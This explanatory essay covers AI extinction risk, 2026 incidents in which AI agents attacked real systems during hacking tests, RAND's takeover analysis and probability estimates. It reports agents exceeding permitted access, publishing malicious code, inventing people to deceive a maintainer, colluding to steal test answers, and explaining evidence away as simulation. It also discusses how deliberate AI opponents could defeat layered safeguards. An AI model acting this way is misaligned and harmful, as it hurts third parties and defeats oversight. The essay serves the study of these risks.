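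Kutasov and colleagues got an equally good result from much less text by training the model on examples in which it helped a person think through an ethical dilemma. The model made no decisions of its own in these examples, but it behaved better when it later faced a dilemma itself. They think the explanations taught it principles it could apply in unfamiliar situations.

Training a model on situations like the test can also make its score misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods. This is a reason to trust a low score more when the developers haven't trained the model on anything similar to the test.

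The three tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, so they don't directly show that this training would prevent a killing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cancelled the rescue in the server room scenario, which is encouraging on that point. Kutasov and colleagues say they still can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat for reward, which led to wider misconduct in Anthropic's November 2025 study.

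## Whether the 2026 break-ins by AI agents were accidents or choices

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking tests of their hacking skills attacked real computer systems, though nobody had told them to attack outsiders. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran one of the tests, had "accidentally attacked other companies". That fairly describes what the institute's staff did, but whether the agents also acted by accident depends on what they knew at the time. Researchers have since replayed several of the incidents to find out.

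### The tasks and the damage

In most of these cases the test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's network and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag. *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, describes four exercises that went wrong. Each agent was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. It wasn't told which systems were off limits.

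Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, published a malicious package in a public software library used by programmers worldwide. Fifteen outside machines installed it. They probably all belonged to security firms that examine new packages, but one of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into the systems of unrelated organisations, stopping when it recognised a real company's name.

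In the remaining case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realised it could no longer finish the exercise and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

AISI's test in July was similar, except that the institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the programmer in charge of the project to accept it. The programmer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. In others,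 the agent had everything it needed and still targeted outsiders.

In a larger incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposedly working alone, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They were trying to cheat on a test, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that the campaign lasted more than four days and also compromised accounts on four other services.

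### How the Claude models explained away the evidence

In July, Anthropic first attributed its incidents mainly to failures of the set-up, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and conceded that it shouldn't have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 everything the model had seen during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its steps. The model could recognise real systems, but it mostly failed to do so when that would have interfered with its plan.

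When researchers paused the transcript shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan and asked whether it might be affecting real systems, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it hardly ever did, even though it had seen more evidence that the internet was real.

In one of these interrupted replays, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The researchers asked why it was going ahead when it had said it wouldn't do so against a real target. It lowered its estimate to 1% or 2% and carried on. This closely resembles the hypothetical reservoir system that estimated a 5% chance of a flood and opened the gates anyway.

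Opus 4.7 made a different kind of mistake. When asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to be there, apparently because it thought the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. But when researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

We know less about what OpenAI's agents believed. Thinking they were in a simulation would be a weak excuse, since stealing the answers from Hugging Face made little sense unless the site was real. At least one agent called what another was doing malicious and refused to take part, so some of them had enough information to reach that judgment. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Reece (2026), attributes much of the behavior to persistence. The agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, and some tried riskier things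 the more effort they put into reasoning.

### What happened when researchers told the model the truth

AISI's replays are the strongest evidence that ignorance wasn't the main problem. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of the work with a shorter summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added notes to its summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it about the situation.

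With about four notes, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. With 16 notes, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some runs did not end with malicious code reaching anyone. Still, extra evidence that a real person would suffer changed the model's statements but not its behavior.

Mythos 5 wasn't alone in this. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

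The models' mistakes also favored one conclusion, that the maintainer was part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad reasons that models gave for thinking so. For example, Mythos 5 took the use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was a staged character, though many human programmers use them. It sometimes even cited the year being 2026. A model that was merely confused should sometimes have made mistakes in the other direction, but the researchers found no clearly bad argument for the maintainer being real. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They had no access to the training, so this is hard to check.

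Mythos 5 behaved better in replays that added a warning or information about the target. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 notes, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. In Anthropic's replays of its own incident, telling Mythos 5 in one line that the target was on the public internet always stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

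One line worked for Anthropic, while 16 notes failed for AISI. The incidents were different, and AISI let the model continue for much longer, but the position of the text probably mattered too. Anthropic's line was in the last thing the model read, while AISI's notes were in a long summary. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of runs if it came last, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more steps since reading it. Mythos 5 seems to have been influenced more by what it had just been doing than by what it had learned a little earlier.

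### Negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose

Criminal law has more precise terms than "accident" and "choice". The American Model Penal Code defines four levels of fault, which are useful for describing what an AI model did even though no court can convict it.

| Level of fault | What it requires | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to notice a serious risk that one should have noticed | The early Opus 4.6, which almost never considered that its targets might be outsiders |
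| Recklessness | Noticing such a risk and taking it without good reason | Mythos 5, when it saw a 5% chance that its target was real |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the harm | Mythos 5 in AISI's replays, if its answers show what it believed while acting |
| Purpose | Trying to bring the harm about, as a means or an end | Deceiving the maintainer, if Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was real |

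An act can be more deliberate in some respects than in others. Mythos 5 certainly meant to deceive whoever was reviewing its code, because its plan depended on doing so. By Ward and colleagues' test, this deception was an intended means, since the model would not have needed to invent supporters if the reviewer had been sure to approve the code anyway. It remains unclear whether the model knew it was deceiving a person.

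Opus 4.7 is hard to classify because its reasoning and its answers suggest different levels of fault. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, which looks like negligence. But when researchers asked it what the system was, it gave an average probability of about 25% that the system belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. A person who broke into a house believing there was a 25% chance it belonged to a stranger would be at least reckless.

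The same difficulty arises for Mythos 5. The argument for calling its conduct reckless is that an agent focused on a task may never use relevant information it has. Suppose the reservoir system can correctly answer, when asked, that opening the gates will drown the town, but doesn't consider this when it plans the day's electricity sales. Then it hasn't weighed the flood against the profit and chosen the profit. This fits AISI's finding that, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the models attacked.

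If absent-mindedness were the whole explanation, asking Mythos 5 about the harm should have helped, but it mostly didn't. When the model admitted to Anthropic's researchers that it might be causing real harm, and they asked why it was continuing, it stopped or did less in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it took back the admission and said that everything was certainly simulated. Most of the admissions were hedged, such as a 10% chance of real harm, so this isn't the same as continuing while certain of doing harm. But deciding, when questioned, that no one real could be harmed suggests more than absent-mindedness.

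Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it isn't. By this standard, if Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, however foolishly, it didn't know that it was attacking anyone. Anthropic tried to find out what it believed with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. At 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output described them as real. The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive.

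Mythos 5 seems to have been reckless in the original incidents, because it had noticed the risk, had no good reason to take it, and never seriously checked. AISI's replays support a harsher judgment, that the model would accept harm to a person it had every reason to believe was real. A weakness of this evidence is that the maintainer in the replays was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right.

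None of this settles how much blame belongs to the people who ran the tests. Yann LeCun was right to complain that they had built bad barriers, and clearer instructions would have prevented some of the damage. But an agent isn't free to break into other people's systems just because its instructions don't forbid it.

### From a stolen flag to a catastrophe

None of the agents showed any sign of wanting to hurt people for its own sake. The clearest evidence is that some of them were willing to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with a way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

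The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would aim at human extinction, and better evidence about whether one would do harm because a task seemed to require it. The indifferent superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would need only the second to destroy humanity. But the harm in these incidents was small, so they don't show how much weight a model gives to human life. An agent that will break into a database to finish an exercise might still refuse to kill one person, let alone everyone, just as most people who exceed the speed limit would never knowingly run anyone over.

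The belief in a simulation is more worrying than the size of the damage suggests. An AI could value human life as much as anyone and still kill people if it had persuaded itself that they weren't real, because it wouldn't apply its values to them. Teaching it better values wouldn't fix that. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of the belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, so it also occurs outside tests. The belief can also mislead software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of harm.

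Anthropic thinks this sort of behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to hack anything. It has also said that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Both could be true, since most tasks don't begin with an instruction to break into a company, but many reach a point where the honest method is blocked and a dishonest one is available.

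Models differ greatly in what they do at such a moment. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises in which an agent could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, did so in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the newer Claude models suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model said in 89% of its runs that its surroundings were fake.

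The models also had different reasons for holding back. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 didn't attack, they mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, so its record looks as clean as Opus 5.5's, but a more capable model that reasoned the same way would face fewer obstacles.

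## Whether an AI that meant to end humanity could do it

An AI that tried to end humanity would face much bigger obstacles than those that held back GPT-5.5, because people live almost everywhere and AI still needs them to keep its power on. But acting deliberately could improve its chances, because safeguards that work well against accidents can work badly against an opponent.

### Accidents and opponents

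Suppose the town below the reservoir has five protections against a flood, such as an alarm, a second barrier downstream and an engineer on duty. Each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent of one another. If the reservoir system miscalculates, the town floods only when all five fail together:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or once in 100,000

Suppose all five rely on the same computer network, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the network has a flaw that would let someone disable everything at once, including the engineer's screens. A miscalculation is unlikely to trigger that flaw, so the chance of an accidental flood hardly changes. But a system trying to cause the flood will look for the flaw, and if it always finds the flaw when there is one, the chance of a flood is about one in ten.

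A shared weakness can also let one accident disable several safeguards, as when a power cut stops both the alarm and the barrier, so multiplying the failure rates is often too optimistic even for accidents. But an accident has to happen in the right place at the right time. If the engineer falls asleep one night in a hundred, a random fault has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening on such a night, while an opponent can wait for one.

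A hostile AI can also try again after failing. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and nobody reacts to the failures, a hundred independent attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If people notice half of the failed attempts and shut the system down for good when they do, its chance of ever succeeding is only 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2%, no matter how many attempts it is prepared to make. Noticing a failed attempt can therefore matter as much as blocking it. Intent helps the defenders only in this respect, because a deliberate attack, unlike an accident, takes preparation that people may discover.

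The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that AI developers use several layers of safeguards because no single one is reliable. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, so five checks by copies of the same AI model might be little more reliable than one.

### Why most disasters leave survivors

Intent matters even more for extinction than for other disasters, because killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a plague that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

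Most disasters also weaken as they go on. A disease spreads more slowly among people who are few and far apart, and a war stops when the armies can no longer fight. But an opponent that meant to kill everyone could keep looking for survivors. RAND's researchers concluded that extinction was implausible in the scenarios they studied unless somebody was trying to cause it.

This argument has two gaps. The researchers themselves warn that a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so two disasters might cause an extinction that neither could cause alone. The argument also holds only for disasters that end. If an AI's factories kept doubling until the Earth was too hot to live on, as MIRI fears, the heat would reach the survivors too, so an AI might cause extinction without intending to.

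### RAND's search for a way to do it

Vermeer's team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction. They considered only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, not whether one would try.

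RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions on the three threats RAND examined.

| Threat | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Extinction is possible, but the team couldn't determine whether it was likely |
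| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in causing it is unclear |

Some people would probably survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads exploded, because people are so numerous and so spread out. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports that RAND also thought strict safeguards would currently stop AI from causing a nuclear launch. That could change if governments gave AI a part in the decision to launch.

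The main obstacle to killing everyone with a disease is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would need another way to reach them. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, even if an AI sped it up. Deliberately heating the planet by stronger means might leave nowhere habitable, but it would require industrial production on a huge scale, hidden from everyone who monitors such activity.

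The team began as sceptics, but they called the climate scenario a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. That result is less comforting than the headline "it would be very hard" suggests.

The team also identified four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and to hide what it was doing
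4. the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

I would question the first item. A person could supply the aim, as the user of ChaosGPT tried to. An AI could also kill everyone while doing something else, as in the example of the overheated Earth. The team's scenarios need something that will carry on through all the later steps, and an aim of extinction would certainly provide that.

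The scenarios also omit a slower route, in which the AI takes power first. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered soon after a bombing raid on Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand. An AI that could frighten the whole world into surrender would not need to hunt down people in hiding. It could take decades to kill everyone, with its victims disarmed and under surveillance. But the Dutch occupation ended after five years because other countries were still free to fight, so an AI following this route would have to defeat or deter every country.

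### What the chimpanzees would leave out

A list of threats can include only those that people have thought of. Stuart Russell makes this objection in an AFP interview in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. If you asked chimpanzees how humans could wipe them out, he says, they "probably wouldn't be able to give you all the right answers". They might think of teeth and heavy branches, but not of guns or a logging company that didn't know they existed.

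Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction, has admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". On Russell's view, we should expect that difficulty, and we can infer little from it about how safe we are.

Nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would find a way to end humanity. If a critic shows that one method would fail, a defender can always say that a superintelligence would use another. The same reasoning would support optimism, since a friendly superintelligence might find a defence that nobody has thought of. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at the firm SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that such doomsday arguments are unsound and called them "sci-fi".

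Both sides have a point, because intelligence can overcome some obstacles more easily than others. Even a superintelligence couldn't turn 12,000 warheads into 12 million until someone had built the factories, so chimpanzee arguments do little to weaken RAND's conclusion about existing arsenals. But secrecy, computer security and the good sense of the people in charge protect us only as long as the attacker can't outthink the defenders, and a superintelligence by definition could.

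Researchers can also test smaller versions of Russell's claim. They could ask security experts to list every way into a computer network and then see whether an AI finds one that isn't on the list. If it often does, we should trust other lists like it less, though we still wouldn't know whether there is an undiscovered way to kill everyone.

Russell told AFP that these fears don't concern current systems, and that he considers human misuse the greater risk for the next year or two.

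### Who would keep the lights on

Current AI has a practical reason not to kill everyone, because it runs in data centres that depend on people for electricity, cooling, repairs and new chips. RAND's researchers expected that once enough people had died, this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down".

Some parts of the infrastructure an AI needs would last much longer than others. Suppose an AI has 10,000 chips, loses 10% of those remaining each year and needs 1,000 to keep going. It would have enough chips for about 22 years. But chips are useless without electricity, and a power grid with no staff might fail within days or weeks. An AI that planned ahead could stockpile solar panels, batteries and spare parts, and these might keep it running for years.

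How long an AI would need to survive without human help depends on why it wants people dead. If extinction is its end goal, it only has to outlast the last survivor, and it may not care what happens to it afterwards. If extinction is a means to something else, such as stopping us from building a rival, dying with us would defeat its purpose, so it would need to be able to survive alone indefinitely. An AI that simply hated us could act sooner, but this is the kind that the fewest researchers expect.

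To survive indefinitely without humans, machines would have to replace themselves faster than they wore out. If robots last five years on average, about 200 of every 1,000 break down each year. Their numbers would shrink if they could build only 150 replacements a year per 1,000 robots, and grow if they could build 250. They would have to do all the work themselves, from mining metal to repairing the machines that make their parts. Advanced chips would probably be the hardest part to make, because they depend on many specialised firms in different countries, but a large enough stockpile could delay the problem.

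This threshold protects people from extinction much better than it protects them from a takeover. Until it has capable robots, an AI could get people to do the work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Companies might also remove the protection by automating mines and power stations to save money, as in the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. An AI could wait for this to happen without doing anything suspicious.

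### What AI systems could do by late 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. Ability is one of three conditions they set for loss of control. They also found that "long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". Agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but they failed at longer ones and lost track of what they had done. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still cited their report's overall conclusion.

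That verdict probably still holds, but the account of how long agents can work is out of date. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models software tasks and works out the task length, measured by how long a human would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. The first four figures in the table are from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last is from Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

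| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of estimate) | 16 hours |

The half-hour and 16-hour figures use different standards, so comparing them overstates how much agents improved in those few months. Bengio and colleagues described tasks that agents finish reliably, while METR's main figure requires success only half the time. Marcus points out that performance looks much lower when METR requires 80% success. METR's estimates are also rough. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for the model.

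METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that progress is still fast and is getting harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues had reported that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months on average. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months.

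Models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Unlike a coding exercise, a campaign against all of humanity couldn't be marked automatically. The AI would also be attempting it for the first time, against people who were reacting to it.

Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests more modest abilities than the benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and 35% of those of four to eight hours, compared with 23% and 13% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that real work is far messier than the benchmarks and that the gap between the two is growing. However, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face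 in July kept their campaign going for days.

An agent that succeeds at each stage of a plan half the time will rarely finish a long one. It would complete a 20-stage plan about once in a million attempts. But if it can try each stage up to four times, its chance rises to more than a quarter, so a great deal depends on whether people notice its failures before it can try again.

No experiment has found a model that consistently aims to cause human extinction, so as far as anyone knows, that one of RAND's four requirements is not met.

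AI's ability to take control of physical systems is no longer hypothetical, but it is still partial. Models began completing expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that a May 2026 AISI appraisal found Claude Mythos to be the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Getting into one simulated plant is much easier than taking control of the real systems that RAND's scenarios would require and keeping control while engineers try to take them back.

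Models can also persuade and deceive people to some extent. In earlier tests by UK AISI, they had some success in talking simulated people into giving them money. But when Mythos 5 pressed a real programmer to accept its malicious code, the programmer refused. Extinction would require a much larger deception. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them very hard to stop, though it expected this limit to change quickly.

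What Bengio and colleagues wrote about self-replication is also partly out of date. They said that models couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. In tests by the research group Palisade, reported by Live in the Future, the best success rate at copying an AI model to other machines rose from about 6% to 81% in a year. However, the most successful model copied a different, openly available model rather than itself, and a copy on someone else's machine still depends on that person's electricity.

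No AI system comes close to surviving without people. Software progress is a poor guide to how long this will last. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This faster progress could soon make AI better at planning, hacking and persuasion. It could also help engineers design better robots, but for now people would still have to build the robots, the mines and the chip factories.

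## How likely people think it is, and how risk analysts reason about it

No AI system has ever tried to wipe out humanity, so nobody can estimate the chance of this happening by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Researchers and forecasters still give estimates, and many of them think a disaster this large deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

### Small chances of enormous losses

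Risk analysts often compare dangers by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a dam has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting in any year and would kill 20,000 people. Its expected loss is 20 deaths a year. If traffic in the same valley kills five people a year, the dam deserves more attention, even though it probably won't burst in the lifetime of anyone now living below it.

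A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected loss of about 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. People can therefore agree that the danger matters while disagreeing about its probability. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for reducing the risk to be a global priority. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50%.

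Expected loss doesn't capture everything bad about extinction. A war certain to kill 80 million people would have the same expected loss as a 1% chance of extinction, but its survivors could rebuild. People also can't learn to avoid extinction by trial and error. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed what had failed. Developers can learn from smaller failures, such as the 2026 break-ins, but only if those failures resemble the one that would kill everyone.

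Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk should take priority over almost every other way of doing good, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, then 10¹⁶ people could still be born. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save, on average:

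10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

This reasoning is troublesome because a large enough loss can outweigh any probability, however small. If somebody claimed that a new video game had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction, banning it would save 10,000 lives on average by Bostrom's figures. Bostrom described a similar problem in a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure that this is a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet.

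The same arithmetic can support opposite policies. A powerful AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise end humanity, and a tiny chance that it does so would count as much as an equally tiny chance that it kills everyone. We could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but it is hard to say what the threshold should be.

This objection would be decisive if the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in a trillion. But if the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 80 million people who are already alive, and we can take that seriously without knowing anything about the next billion years. So the strength of the objection depends largely on whether the probability is as high as 1%.

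### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of catastrophe by dividing the argument into premises and giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. He considered only catastrophes in which AI systems take power from people by 2070, and only systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them.

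| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
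| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for similar catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The result changes in proportion to the probability assigned to each premise. If the chance that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones is 80% instead of 40%, the result doubles to about 10%. A reader who agrees with Thorstad that AIs probably wouldn't seek power so harmfully might give the trillion-dollar premise only 5%, which would reduce the result to 0.4%.

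Progress in AI since 2021 also affects the estimate. Someone who is now certain that such systems are possible and that companies have strong incentives to build them, but keeps Carlsmith's other figures, gets 9.9%. Even that may be too low, because Carlsmith took into account that researchers might have 50 years to work on alignment when he estimated how difficult it would be. Anyone who expects these systems within a few years has a reason to raise the alignment figure too.

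Multiplying the probabilities also turns modest differences of opinion into large ones. Someone who assigns each of the six premises a probability of 60% ends up at about 5%, while someone who assigns each 90% ends up at about 53%, although both think each premise is probably true. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

Critics of this method say that long chains of premises mislead people into giving low estimates. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may hesitate to give any premise more than 90%, so adding premises lowers the estimate. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty multiply to 12%.

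People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of a later one. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the usual safeguards and warnings would have failed, so further failures would be more likely than they seem today. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong economic incentive.

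Carlsmith discusses all three problems. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer premises can also hide how many things have to go wrong. He also worried that his whole picture was "a very specific way things could go", and that most of the people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling on 5%.

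### What the warnings of 2026 were about

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, but he didn't give a probability. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

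In September, Paul Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In a November lecture, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" but declined to put a number on it. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast.

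Christiano's definition of a takeover doesn't require anyone to die, though he thinks many people probably would. Combining his 15% with Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill everyone about a quarter of the time gives about a 4% chance of extinction within three years. That calculation is rough and relies on two people's guesses, but it shows that comparing Christiano's 15% directly with Hubinger's 10% would be misleading.

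Christiano also told his audience that the most likely cause of their deaths was "an AI accident". It would be an accident in the sense that the developers wouldn't have wanted it. But he was describing AI systems that pursue their own goals and can't be stopped, and those systems might well foresee the deaths.

Other estimates rest on different assumptions or cover different outcomes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 10% to 25% chance that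 "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That wording would also cover a war that people started with AI's help.

Axios reports even wider disagreement about "p(doom)", the popular name for such guesses. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

### What researchers, forecasters and AI models answer

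The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the average to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that answers ranged from 0% to 70% even without the lowest and highest 5%.

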